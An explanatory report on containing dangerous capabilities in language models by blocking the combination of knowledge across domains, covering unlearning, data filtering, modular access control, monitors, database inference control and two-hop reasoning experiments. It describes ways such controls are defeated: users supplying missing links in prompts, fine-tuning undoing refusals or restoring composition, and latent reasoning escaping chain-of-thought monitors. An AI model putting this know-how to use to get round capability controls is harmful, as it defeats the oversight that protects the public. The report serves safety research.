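# Can dangerous capabilities be contained by stopping AI models from combining knowledge across domains?

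## What it would mean to stop a model from combining knowledge

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text from a vast collection of documents on almost every subject. Some of those documents contain dangerous knowledge, and developers have two main ways to keep it out of a model. They can leave chosen documents out of the training data, which is called data filtering, or change a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge, which is called machine unlearning. Both methods require someone to identify the dangerous material first, which is hard when a harmful ability depends on many individually harmless pieces of knowledge.

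*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) traces this difficulty to the difference between knowledge and capabilities. In the paper's usage, knowledge is usually localized, like a particular fact or pattern, while a capability is the ability to perform a type of task and draws on many pieces of knowledge, possibly from several domains. A harmful capability can therefore emerge from knowledge that looks harmless. In the paper's examples, a model that has lost a particular synthesis route might rebuild it from the ordinary chemistry it still holds, and a model might reconstruct a security exploit from basic programming concepts. The paper calls preventing this a "critical challenge" and offers no solution.

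The paper is a survey and an argument, with no experiments of its own. Its chemistry and security cases illustrate what might happen, but it does not measure how often models combine knowledge across domains or how useful the result would be to an attacker.

Composition is the technical term for using two or more separately learned pieces of knowledge together to reach a conclusion that none of them gives alone. Whether anyone can block specific compositions and leave the rest of a model's reasoning intact depends a good deal on how models store knowledge.

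### How a model stores and combines what it learns

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe a neural network as layers of simple processing units, or neurons, with connections of varying strength between them. Each strength is a number, a weight or parameter, and a mid-sized language model has tens of billions of these. During training, a program feeds the network text in small pieces (tokens, roughly words or parts of words) and has it assign a probability to every possible next token. An error measure, the loss *L*, is high when the network gave the true next token a low probability. For each parameter *w* the program computes a gradient, ∂*L*/∂*w*, which is the rate at which the loss would change if *w* grew slightly. It then moves *w* a small step the other way:

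*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here η sets the size of the step. Training repeats this over billions or trillions of examples, and in the ordinary procedure nobody decides where in the network a fact will end up. As Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, a developer can delete an entry from a database but has no clean way to find and delete a piece of information in a model's parameters. (Gradient routing, a newer technique, gives developers some say in the matter by controlling which parameters may learn from which data.)

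Most leading models are transformers. In a transformer each token has its own vector, a long list of numbers that the layers revise one after another. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from the vectors of other tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then processes each vector separately. Both parts add their result to the vector instead of replacing it:

*h* ← *h* + attention(*h*, other tokens), then *h* ← *h* + MLP(*h*)

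Researchers call this running total the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, describes it as a shared channel through which the parts of a transformer exchange information. Attention mostly moves information between positions in the text, and the MLPs often retrieve facts.

*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) gives an idealized example of how these parts work together to process the name "Michael Jordan". Attention carries information from "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". The MLP there combines the two names into a pattern that stands for the person. Its weights link that pattern to stored facts about him, which the MLP adds to the stream. Another attention step carries the facts to the end of the sentence, where the model uses them to predict the next word.

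A model combines information even to recognize a two-word name. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the general process, in which attention brings in information and MLPs combine it. The design doesn't separate subjects, so a fact from virology and a fact from chemistry enter the same residual stream, and any later layer can use both. Blocking one kind of combination therefore requires singling it out from a process that runs all the time, on every topic.

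After this first phase, developers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, for instance to make it follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. To save computation, they may freeze the original weights and train only a small added set, called an adapter. Fine-tuning is also used for elicitation, which means deliberately trying to bring out a capability that a model may still have after someone has tried to remove it.

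A model can combine two facts inside the network without writing anything down, which is called latent reasoning. Many recent models can also combine facts through a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning they write out before they answer. The model writes the result of one step, reads it back through attention, and uses it in the next step.

### A chain of two links

Suppose a model learns "a leads to b" from domain A and "b leads to c" from domain B. Both statements are harmless, and both are useful to people in those fields. Only "a leads to c" is harmful, and no document in the training data states it. A filter that searches for the harmful statement finds nothing to remove, but the model can still infer it from the other two.

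One response is to remove A or B, which breaks the chain. Research on unlearning has separately arrived at the same idea. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) calls unlearning "superficial" when it removes the target fact but leaves other facts that imply it. Deep unlearning requires that the target cannot be deduced from the remaining facts using a given set of logical rules.

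*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the a-b-c case, using facts from the Harry Potter novels. A model that has lost the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can still infer it if it retains the facts that both are children of Arthur and Molly. The method starts from a target fact and searches the model for chains of other facts that support it, partly by prompting the model and partly by decoding its intermediate layers. It discards chains that do not imply the target. It then weights each fact by the model's confidence in it and picks the set with the lowest total weight that breaks every remaining chain. It adds those facts to the forget set, the data whose knowledge is to be removed. The a-b-c case has a single chain, so the method would delete whichever link the model was less confident in.

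Wang and colleagues picked 100 targets for each of two open models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B-Base, and scored how far the supporting chains had weakened, from 0 for an untouched model to 1 when every chain breaks. Two of the five unlearning algorithms they tried also train on a retain set, which is data whose knowledge the model should keep. With one of these two, NPO-GDR, Gemma scored 0.39 after unlearning the targets alone. Unlearning every supporting fact as well raised the score to almost 1, but the model then gave its old answer to only 20% of questions about neighboring facts, compared with about 90% before. The minimum cut scored 0.58 and preserved 84% of those answers. It was less effective with more targets, and its average score on Qwen fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200, which Wang and colleagues attribute in part to chains that the search had missed.

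These scores measure confidence in the premises, and a model could in principle still produce the conclusion by a route that the search never found. On Qwen, four of the five algorithms scored about 0.8 from unlearning the targets alone, so much of the damage to the premises was spillover, or perhaps some targets were premises for others. The experiment does show that breaking a chain by deleting a link takes a true and harmless fact away from every user.

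In dual-use fields, removing knowledge can also make a model less safe. Barez and colleagues note that a model without detailed knowledge of software vulnerabilities may fail to recognize and avoid them. Users can also fill the gap through prompts. Bogen and colleagues describe how a model can combine what it has learned about similar people with a few details in a prompt to infer the health status of somebody whose data its developers had removed. Similarly, a user can give a model without domain B the missing link by pasting "b leads to c" into a prompt.

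A developer can restrict who gets B instead of deleting it for everyone. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) observe that the knowledge needed to make vaccines overlaps with the knowledge needed to develop biological weapons, so a developer with one model for everybody must either give the capability to all users or withhold it from all. They think the ideal remedy would be to train a separate model on filtered data for each "capability profile", meaning each set of capabilities that some group of users should have, but this is far too expensive for large models. They approximate it with a single model that has a switchable module (a set of parameters for one domain) for each sensitive subject, including virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics.

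With such a model, only a user with access to both A and B can get from a to c. Roland and colleagues count it as a strength that an operator can turn on several modules together without losing performance, and for a hospital or a laboratory it surely is. An operator could prohibit turning on A and B at once. But then nobody would have a model with both, and a person with access to each version could still ask each for its half and work out the last step without a model.

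The remaining aim is to keep A and B in the model, available to the same user, and block only their joint use. The model would answer questions about a and b, and questions about b and c, but would fail to connect a with c. A user who can ask both questions can easily join two answers, so the block makes sense only where the joining is hard, for example when the chain has thirty links and the user doesn't know which thirty facts, out of millions, belong to it. In those cases the model also relies most on its general reasoning, which the block is supposed to leave intact.

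A model's ability to combine facts can vary separately from its knowledge of them. *Composition Collapse* (2026) found a gap of 47 percentage points in this ability between two models whose knowledge of the individual facts was indistinguishable. The weaker model had learned by imitating the other's reasoning, and its weakness was not targeted at a chosen pair of domains, as a selective block would have to be. An experiment on such a block would need to show that the model still knows "a leads to b" and "b leads to c", that it fails to infer "a leads to c" even under elicitation, and that it can still complete unrelated chains of the same length. Most experiments so far have instead tested removing knowledge or restricting access.

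### Where a block could act

In *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026), Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues sort the ways of limiting a model into three layers, by whether they act on the training data, on what the model learns from it, or on the system around the finished model.

The first place to intervene is the training data. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), most leading laboratories use at least basic filtering, and earlier work found that filtering the training data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model made it ten times as robust to adversarial fine-tuning as the best post-training safeguards did. But filtering is a crude way to stop a model from combining A and B. It can remove A, B, or the documents that discuss both. Removing only the joint documents deprives the model of worked examples but still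 lets it learn A and B separately. Siddiqui and colleagues add that filtering has to catch nearly every relevant document, and that a model may re-derive the harmful knowledge from benign data.

The learning layer covers unlearning, refusal training and direct edits to the weights. Siddiqui and colleagues stress that suppressing a capability is different from removing it. A developer can train a model to refuse any question about a and c, but the two links stay in the weights, and later fine-tuning may undo the refusal.

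In mixture-of-experts models, another possible point of control is routing. A learned router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. If domain A sat in some experts and domain B in others, a rule could forbid the model to use both. The rule would have to cover whole conversations rather than single tokens, because routing selects only which MLP parameters process each token. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) explains that all tokens share the same attention layers and that every expert reads from and writes to the same residual stream. Once an expert on A has written b into the stream, an expert on B can use it in a later layer or at a later token.

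The written chain of thought is easier to inspect. A monitor, usually another model, could check whether b appears as an intermediate step between a and c. This works as long as the model writes b down, but models can also take both steps inside the network without writing b down. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) found that how often they succeed depends on how the network represents b.

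That monitor already belongs to the third layer, the surrounding system, which also includes filters on the model's inputs and outputs. Siddiqui and colleagues consider this layer the best suited to harms that arise from composition. Their paper is a position paper and no experiment backs the claim, but it is plausible because an output filter can check for "a leads to c" without any record of the facts behind it. The filter still has to detect the harmful conclusion, which is difficult if nobody has thought of that conclusion before.

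Information-flow control comes closer to a literal ban on joint use. Each document in the prompt carries a label, the system works out which documents influenced an answer, and the answer inherits their labels. A policy could then withhold any answer that carries both label A and label B. The method can give firm guarantees if the labels are trustworthy, although estimating each document's influence may take more computation than writing the answer. But it applies only to documents in the prompt, and the a-b-c problem lies mostly in knowledge the model absorbed in training, which has no labels.

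People who download a model's weights can run it without any of these outer safeguards. For such open-weight models, Siddiqui and colleagues regard controlling the training data as the most robust defense. In the a-b-c case, that means leaving A or B out of the data.

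## Formal arguments about controlling inference

The problem of harmless facts that add up to a secret is older than language models. From the mid-1970s, the US Department of Defense funded research on databases that hold both classified and unclassified records. A user without clearance sees only the unclassified records but may work out some of the classified ones. *NCSC Technical Report*, a survey by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues for the US National Computer Security Center, distinguishes two forms of the problem. The inference problem is that users can deduce secret information from data they are allowed to see. The aggregation problem arises when a collection is more sensitive than any single item in it. Neither requires anyone to break a security mechanism, because the leak comes from what the data mean.

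Some aggregation problems have a simple solution. A company may treat its employees' names and its salary figures as public but keep secret who earns what. The database designer can store the link between names and salaries as a separate object and label it secret. An intelligence agency's telephone book is harder to protect because each entry is unclassified but the whole book is classified. There is no single link to label, so somebody has to decide how many entries are too many. Ashby and colleagues describe the same problem with a list of Army units, and they note that some researchers consider such policies fundamentally unsound. A harmful capability made of dozens of ordinary facts resembles the telephone book because it also has no single link to label.

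Inference is difficult to control because people infer things in many ways. Ashby and colleagues list deduction, induction, analogy, rules of thumb and statistics, among others. Much of the formal work makes a "closed-world assumption", under which the secret and every fact that could reveal it are in the database, but real adversaries also use common knowledge and their own expertise. Even within the database, checking for every possible inference may be impractical. *Inference Detection in Database Systems* describes the general problem as NP-complete, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that solves every large case in a reasonable time. The paper's method audits users' queries and the answers for five types of inference and is not meant to find every inference.

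### The Chinese Wall

One way around this difficulty is to control what each user can see without trying to determine what the user could infer from it. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) formalized a rule, which had the force of law in British finance, that an analyst who has seen one company's confidential plans may not advise its competitor. The model groups files into company datasets and puts the datasets of competing companies into one conflict-of-interest class. A user may open a file if it belongs to a dataset the user has already opened, or to a conflict class in which the user has opened nothing. An analyst who first opens Oil Company A's files can still open Bank A's, but not Oil Company B's. Starting with Oil Company B would have blocked access to Oil Company A instead.

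Brewer and Nash prove that under this rule nobody can open more than one dataset per class, so a firm needs at least as many analysts as its largest class has datasets. They also find that controlling what people read is not enough. If one analyst copies figures from Oil Company A into Bank A's files, a colleague who works on Bank A and Oil Company B can read them there. A further rule therefore lets users write to a dataset only if they cannot read confidential files from any other, which keeps confidential information in its own dataset.

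The proofs assume that users know only what the system has recorded them opening. Brewer and Nash also assume that a firm can disguise company data well enough for anyone to read it safely, and they explicitly set aside the problem of inference. *Chinese Wall Security Policy Model*, a later book chapter, reports that Lin found a major flaw in the original proof the same year. The conflict classes are also crude, because if company X competes with Y, and Y competes with Z, the model separates X from Z even if they do not compete.

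### Deleting knowledge or forbidding combinations

An example shows why a rule against combinations is attractive. Suppose a model knows five facts or techniques, labelled a, b, c, d and e. (Earlier, each letter stood for one end of a link.) Harm follows from {a,b}, {a,c} or {b,c,d}. Benefits follow from {a,e}, {b,d}, {c,e} and {d,e}.

No single deletion prevents the harm. Without a, the model still has {b,c,d}. Without b it has {a,c}, without c it has {a,b}, and deleting d or e leaves both harmful pairs. The developer has to delete two pieces, and only four choices work:

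| Measure | Benefits that remain |
|---|---|
| Delete a and b | {c,e}, {d,e} |
| Delete a and c | {b,d}, {d,e} |
| Delete b and c | {a,e}, {d,e} |
| Delete a and d | {c,e} |
| Forbid the joint uses ab, ac and bc | {a,e}, {b,d}, {c,e}, {d,e} |

Preventing every harm by deletion loses at least two of the four benefits. Forbidding the model from using three pairs together loses none, because every harmful combination contains a forbidden pair and no benefit requires one. The rule against bc is slightly broader than necessary, since b and c do harm only in combination with d, but it loses no benefits in this example.

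More generally, if a developer forbids exactly the harmful combinations, the only benefits lost are those that require one. Deletion loses these benefits too, because it must remove at least one piece of every harmful combination. So forbidding combinations never loses more benefits than deletion and often loses fewer. This advantage shrinks when harmful combinations are also useful. If {a,b} led to a vaccine as well as a weapon, forbidding it would prevent both.

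A Chinese Wall could enforce the three prohibitions by putting a, b and c in one conflict class, and d and e each in a class of its own. Each user could then have d, e and one of the other three. A user who chose a would get the benefits {a,e} and {d,e}, the same as from a model without b and c. Each user would therefore be no better off than under the deletions that lose the fewest benefits, although three users who chose differently would have all four benefits between them. To give one person all four, the system must let that person use a, b and c in turn and intervene only when two of them are about to be combined, which stops only people who cannot combine them without the model.

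Both versions need a complete list of harmful combinations, or of the rules that generate them. Testing each part separately cannot replace such a list. Spera (2026) shows this with a deliberately simple proof in *Safety is Non-Compositional*. The framework consists of capabilities and rules of the form "these together enable that one". The closure of a set is everything that the rules can produce from it, and a set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. Suppose the only rule is that *u* and *v* together enable the forbidden *f*. Then {*u*} and {*v*} are each safe, but {*u*,*v*} is not. Spera acknowledges that logicians and security researchers already knew of this phenomenon. It matters for any model with switchable modules, since two modules that each pass a safety test may fail one when combined.

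Once somebody has written down the rules, computing a closure is fast, and the time grows only in proportion to their total length. A list of the harmful combinations themselves can be enormous. If a harmful project needs 30 ingredients and each is available from two sources, there are 2³⁰ minimal combinations, more than a billion. (Spera also states that deciding whether a given combination is minimal is coNP-complete, which would mean that nobody knows a fast method. That is a mistake. A program can compute the closure of the whole set, then leave out one piece at a time and compute it again.)

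Finding the rules is the harder task, and the Harry Potter experiment gives some idea of how incomplete a search can be. Wang and colleagues searched Gemma for chains of facts that supported their targets and found 1,376 that survived checking, compared with 2,794 in a reference graph they had built from the novels. The search found at least one chain for 93% of the targets, but would have found one for only 76% without decoding the model's intermediate layers. Relations among characters in novels are surely easier to map than the routes to a result in chemistry.

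The block also depends on a mediator that tracks every use of every piece of information. On Brewer and Nash's computer, the mediator is the access log, which records what users opened but can't record what they learned elsewhere.

### What outside information can do

In 1977, the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn anything about an individual that they could not have learned without it. Dwork and Naor (2010) prove in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* that outside information makes an absolute guarantee of this goal impossible.

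Suppose a person's exact height is secret, and a database gives the average height of women of each nationality. Someone who has heard that Terry Gross, an American broadcaster, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can use the database to work out her height, even if she isn't in it. Without the database, the hint reveals little.

The theorem extends this to almost any useful release. Let *w* be what users learn from the release, written as a string of bits, and let *y* be a secret of ℓ bits about the data. The simpler version of the proof makes these assumptions:

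- Nobody can guess *w* in advance with a probability above 2^−(3ℓ+Υ), where Υ is a safety margin.
- The data contain a secret of length ℓ with probability at least 1 − γ.
- Without a hint, nobody can produce a secret from the release with a probability above some small μ.

Somebody who knows the data can then construct a damaging hint. A function called a randomness extractor turns *w* and a random seed *s* into ℓ almost random bits, *r*. The hint consists of *s* and a scrambled copy of *y*, in which each bit is flipped wherever *r* has a 1. To anyone without the release, the scrambled copy looks like noise. Anyone with the release knows *w*, computes *r*, undoes the flips and reads *y*. Access to the release raises the chance of exposing the secret by at least

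Δ = 1 − (γ + μ + δ + 2^−ℓ)

where δ is a bound on how far *r* departs from perfect randomness. When all four terms are small, the release makes the difference between almost no chance and near certainty. A more general version covers releases that answer some of the questions wrongly, so moderate noise doesn't solve the problem.

The theorem does not apply to a system that outputs nothing or pure noise, so Dwork and Naor identify the obstacle as "usefulness itself". They also call their adversary "arguably contrived". The proof shows that a damaging hint exists, but doesn't establish whether any real attacker is likely to have it. For a language model, the release is whatever the model will answer, and the hint may be a missing piece of information that the user already has. A developer cannot promise that a useful model will never reveal anything harmful, whatever the user already knows,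 but the theorem doesn't rule out protection against people with ordinary knowledge.

Dwork and Naor's alternative is a relative guarantee, differential privacy. A randomized procedure *K* has this property if, for any two datasets *D*₁ and *D*₂ that differ in one person's data, and any set *S* of possible outputs,

Pr[*K*(*D*₁) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*K*(*D*₂) ∈ *S*]

Under differential privacy, a harmful disclosure may still happen, but one person's data can change its probability by a factor of at most e^ε, which is close to 1 when ε is small. For a group of *n* people the limit grows to e^(ε*n*), which makes the guarantee unsuitable for confining a whole domain. If a training procedure has ε = 0.1 per document, adding one document raises the probability of any output by at most about 11%, but adding a thousand could raise it by a factor of e^100, which is no protection. Differential privacy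 is designed to let a model learn what large groups of records have in common, and that includes knowledge of virology or chemistry.

### Leakage through permitted answers

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, adapt this line of reasoning to language models. They consider a user who wants the answer to a forbidden question and learns about it only through permitted answers. Let *p* be the probability that the user assigns to the correct answer beforehand, and *p*′ the probability afterwards. The leakage is

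*p*′ · log(*p*′ / *p*)

The logarithm alone would be the same for a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, because both are ninefold. Multiplying by *p*′ gives about 1.98 for the rise to 0.9 and only 0.02 for the rise to 0.009 (with natural logarithms). If several answers count as forbidden knowledge, the measure adds up their values. It does not count growing confidence in answers that are not forbidden.

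In this framework, a censorship mechanism is any randomized procedure that alters the model's responses before they reach the user. It meets the safety standard for *k* questions if the expected leakage is at most ε for every possible choice of questions and every set of prior beliefs on a specified list.

Nobody can check every set of *k* questions, so Glukhov and colleagues derive a bound from the leakage of single answers. If each answer leaks at most ε, then *k* answers leak at most *k*ε plus a term for the dependence between them. This term disappears if the answers are deterministic, or independent given the user's prior beliefs. Under those conditions, a provider can keep total leakage over a thousand questions to at most 1 by limiting each answer to 0.001. The provider also has to know that the thousand questions came from the same person, or from people who share what they learn.

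Their second theorem limits how useful such a system can be. Usefulness here means the information that an honest user gains about some question of their own. For every forbidden question and every set of adversary beliefs on the list,

usefulness ≤ ε + *H* + *I*

*H* is how uncertain someone who knew the forbidden answer would still be about the honest user's question. *I* is how much the response would inform an adversary about answers that are not forbidden. Someone who knew how to make a weapon would still be almost as uncertain about a baker's question, so *H* is large and the ceiling on what the baker can learn is high. If the forbidden knowledge would settle a vaccine researcher's question, *H* is close to zero, and the researcher can learn little more than ε unless *I* is large. Each forbidden question sets its own ceiling and the lowest one applies, so forbidding another question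 can only reduce what the system may usefully say.

The theorem sets an upper limit on usefulness but doesn't show that any mechanism reaches it. It also takes the list of forbidden questions and answers as given, and it concerns information, whereas a block on composition is meant to withhold reasoning. In standard information theory, an ideal reasoner learns nothing from seeing two known facts combined, because the facts already imply the conclusion. But for a person who would never have found a thirty-link chain, seeing the links combined may be the most valuable part of the answer. Glukhov and colleagues can account for that help when *p* and *p*′ are the beliefs of a real, limited reasoner, but such a reasoner need not update its beliefs as probability theory requires.

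### From query systems to neural networks

The negative results carry over to neural networks fairly well, because neither depends on how the system stores its knowledge. Dwork and Naor's theorem applies to any mechanism that meets its assumptions, including one that answers questions interactively, and Glukhov and colleagues treat the model as a black box. Dwork and Naor's theorem applies less directly, because it assumes the secrets belong to a database drawn at random. Laws of chemistry aren't drawn at random, so the probabilities have to represent what the user doesn't know.

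The protective results are much harder to apply to neural networks because they need discrete objects. Brewer and Nash's log has a row for each user and a column for each file, but a network has no files. Almost all the parameters in an ordinary transformer contribute to every answer, so a developer can at best estimate how much an answer would have changed without b. The rule on writing would fail immediately because the residual stream resembles a single folder holding an analyst's notes on every client.

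Networks also generalize, so the list of harmful combinations can be incomplete. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* defines success relative to a given set of deduction rules, but a network may infer a fact by analogy with similar cases. Suppose the model in the five-piece example can guess b from d and e. Then {a,d,e} is harmful too, although it contains none of the three forbidden pairs. Deleting b and c would no longer prevent the harm, because the model could reconstruct b and use it with a. In a database, by contrast, a deleted record can be recovered only if the remaining records and the known rules imply it.

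An AI agent, a model that fetches documents and calls tools, can leave a record of what it fetched because that information exists as discrete objects outside the model's weights. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) restates the aggregation problem for this setting: one agent may read dataset X and another dataset Y, each with permission, while a third combines them into something the user should not see. Tallam finds no single mechanism that resolves such cases but describes a partial one, a system by Palumbo and colleagues that tracks how tool calls, results and messages depend on one another and checks them against written rules. It raised compliance with policy from 48% to 93%. Like information-flow control, such a system does not cover what a model recalls from its own weights.

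The formal models overstate the risk in one respect, because they usually assume that a reasoner draws every conclusion its rules allow. *Composition Collapse* found that a language model can know the individual facts and still fail to combine them. A particular model may therefore be unable to reach a harmful conclusion that is derivable in the formal model, at least until someone trains it further or finds a better prompt.

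## Experiments on combining separately learned facts

To answer the question "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?", a model needs two facts: John Lennon performed the song, and his spouse was Yoko Ono. Researchers call this a two-hop question. Lennon is the bridge entity, or b in the a-b-c chain, because he is the answer to the first step and the subject of the second.

A correct answer doesn't prove that the model took both steps. Many documents mention *Imagine* and Yoko Ono together, so the model may have learned to associate the two. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* describes a test that leaves out questions whose first and last entities might have appeared together in training data. Without written reasoning, the best models scored 80% when the bridge was a country but only 5% when it was a year. The models could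 therefore combine some facts without writing out the steps, but their success depended heavily on the kind of fact.

Nobody can reliably search a whole training corpus for such shortcuts. Researchers can avoid the problem by inventing the facts themselves.

### Tests with invented facts

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) made up 693 short chains of facts about fictional people. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The two-hop question is "Where was Russ's spouse born?"

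They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on these chains. The training data contained both facts of every chain in separate documents, with 30 phrasings of each fact so that the models would learn the facts and not just particular sentences. For 450 of the chains, the data also contained the two-hop question, once with only the city as the answer and once with an answer that named the spouse first, so that the models could learn how to combine facts. The two-hop questions about the other 243 chains appeared only in the test.

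All four models could recall the individual facts. They did well on the held-out questions when they wrote out the intermediate step, but were no more accurate than chance when they had to answer immediately. A model can improve gradually without its accuracy rising, so Balesni and colleagues also looked at the loss of the two open models, Llama and Qwen. Throughout training, the loss on the correct answers stayed about as high as the loss on answers shuffled at random among the questions.

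The models knew both links and had seen hundreds of chains combined, yet they could not silently combine new ones. This might encourage a developer who wants to keep domains A and B apart, but models could silently combine facts when Balesni and colleagues changed where the facts came from.

In one variation, the two facts of a chain always appeared in the same training document, and Llama then answered some of the held-out questions without written reasoning. This may not have been composition in the strict sense, because a model that reads about Russ and Showing in the same document can learn to associate them directly, without going through Hay. Either way, documents that state both facts can give a model the conclusion even if none of them states it, which is a reason for developers to filter out documents that discuss both A and B.

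Llama also sometimes succeeded without fine-tuning when the prompt contained the facts, mixed with those of ten other chains. Its attention layers could then access both facts directly in the text, so the model did not have to retrieve them from its weights.

The last variation is closest to how a real model would acquire dangerous knowledge. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama only the first fact of each chain, such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala". It had to know the second, such as who created Scala, from pretraining. They repeated this with 17 sets of about 20 invented facts. Llama recalled more than 99% of the new facts, knew about 65% of the real ones and correctly answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions without writing out its reasoning. It could not have used a shortcut, because Nadia Hassan-Virtanen is invented and no earlier document links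 her to anybody. Llama would have scored about 65% if it had always combined the facts it knew, so it failed to combine them more often than it succeeded.

Balesni and colleagues were surprised by this success and could not explain why one natural fact made such a difference. They warn that models can pass tests on real facts by memorization, and that tests on invented facts can make models look less capable than they are. Most of what a model knows about virology or chemistry comes from pretraining, so the complete failure with two invented facts is probably the less relevant result for a developer.

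### Why knowing both facts is not enough

Each token passes through a transformer's layers only once. To answer a two-hop question without writing out the intermediate step, a model therefore has to look up the intermediate answer b in an early layer and then use b to look up the final answer c in a later one. If the model finds b only in layer 20 but stores "b leads to c" in layer 10, layer 10 has already run by the time b is available.

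Balesni and colleagues tested whether this problem explains why models fail to combine invented facts. If it were the only cause, about half the chains would have their facts in the right order by chance, and accuracy would be near 50%. They also tried to force the right order in Llama, which has 32 layers, by training only the layers up to 12 on the first fact of each chain and only layers 12 to 24 on the second. They then trained all the layers on two-hop examples, but the model still failed to connect the facts. They also tried rewarding the network for representing the bridge in a middle layer. It learned to do so for the training questions but not for new ones.

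Lookup order therefore cannot be the whole explanation. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) examines whether models look facts up in this order at all.

Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, consider another difficulty. The same fact can be the first step of one question and the second step of another, so a model that answers silently may need one copy of it in the early layers and another in the later ones. Let *f*(*x*, *r*) be a lookup that returns the person who stands in relation *r* to *x*. The best friend of Bob's boss is then

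*f*(*f*(Bob, boss), best friend)

A model that writes down the name of Bob's boss can use the same lookup twice, because it starts again from the first layer. A model that answers silently has to compute

*f*₂(*f*₁(Bob, boss), best friend)

where *f*₁ and *f*₂ hold the same facts in different layers. With *N* people and *R* relations, one copy of the facts takes about *N* · *R* · log₂*N* bits, and two copies take twice as much. The model could also memorize the answer to every two-hop question separately, but that would take *N* · *R*² · log₂*N* bits, or 17 times as much as one copy if there are 17 relations.

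Johnston and colleagues trained small transformers, with at most 15 million parameters, on thousands of fictional people with 17 relations each, then estimated how much information the models had stored. Assuming a limit of about 2 bits per parameter, as earlier research found, the results best fitted two copies of each fact when the models answered without written reasoning and one copy when they reasoned in writing. Johnston and colleagues do not regard this as conclusive, and their own models stored only about 1.6 bits per parameter even when they learned only single facts. However, the pattern of errors also supported the two-copy explanation, because it was what one would expect if a model can use a fact as the first or second step of a new question only after using it in that position during training.

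Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found that after long training, a model could combine two facts it had never seen together, but only if the second had appeared in other two-hop examples, which each combine two facts. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 facts about 2,000 invented entities, along with 273,600 two-hop examples. They kept 5% of the facts out of the two-hop examples, so the model saw these only on their own. After long training, the model could use one of these facts as the first in a pair, but it always failed when one came second.

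Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to what the model's lower and upper layers each learn to do. On a two-hop question, the model has identified the bridge, b, by layer 5, and the upper layers must then look up a fact about it. Training on single facts does not prepare them for this, because when the model answers "b leads to c" alone, the lower layers already find c and the upper layers only have to turn it into output. To check this explanation, the researchers tried to predict the final layer's vector from the one at layer 5 with a linear formula. It worked almost perfectly for single facts and much less well for two-hop questions, in which the upper layers have more to do.

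This account would explain both of the results that puzzled Balesni and colleagues. The second facts in their held-out chains had appeared only on their own. A real fact, such as who created Scala, has probably appeared in many contexts during pretraining, including some where the model had to use it as a later step. The account also explains why written reasoning helps so much. Once the model has written "Hay", the name enters at the first layer like any other token, leaving the kind of single-fact question the model can already answer.

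### How firm the obstacle is

The first fact can also be the obstacle. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* reports experiments in which three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters learned new facts through fine-tuning, such as that a person had become a citizen of Japan. The models could state the new fact almost every time. But when a question required them to combine it with something they already knew about the country, such as its head of state, they were right only about 30% of the time, compared with a little over half when both facts were old. Many of their wrong answers were simply "Japan".

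The second lookup worked. When the researcher replaced the middle-layer vector at the bridge position with the model's usual representation of the new country, accuracy on Qwen2.5 rose from at most 28% to about 55%. Fine-tuning had taught the models to produce the word "Japan" without changing how the middle layers represented the person's country, so the second lookup still used the old country.

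A modified training method largely removed the problem. It adds a term to the loss that pulls the vector at the bridge toward the model's representation of the new entity:

*L* = *L*ₗₘ + *w* · (*L*ᵣₑₐ𝒹 + *L*ₖₑₑₚ)

Here *L*ₗₘ is the ordinary language-model loss, *L*ᵣₑₐ𝒹 measures the distance between the two vectors, *L*ₖₑₑₚ penalizes changes to other people's countries, and *w* weights the two added terms. With this method the three models answered between 62% and 71% of the questions, more than with their old knowledge, even though the training data contained no two-hop questions. Someone who can fine-tune a model may therefore be able to restore silent composition with little effort, so a test that finds two facts unconnected is weak evidence of what the model can do after elicitation.

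Changing the architecture can also help. A looped transformer runs the same layers twice, so the second pass can look up a fact in the same place as the first, without needing another copy. Zhang and colleagues found that a small looped model correctly answered 97% of the questions whose second fact had appeared only on its own, and 84% when both facts had. A standard model had stayed near chance on both kinds of question.

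In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) got a less favorable result from looping alone. They invented two worlds of 500 entities each and trained models on single facts from both, but on two-hop examples from only the first. On two-hop questions about the second world, a standard transformer and two looped transformers scored at most 1.2%. Zhang and Chen note that looped models can do better with many more two-hop examples per fact. Their main experiment used two such examples for each fact in the first world, whereas Zhang and colleagues had used about seven.

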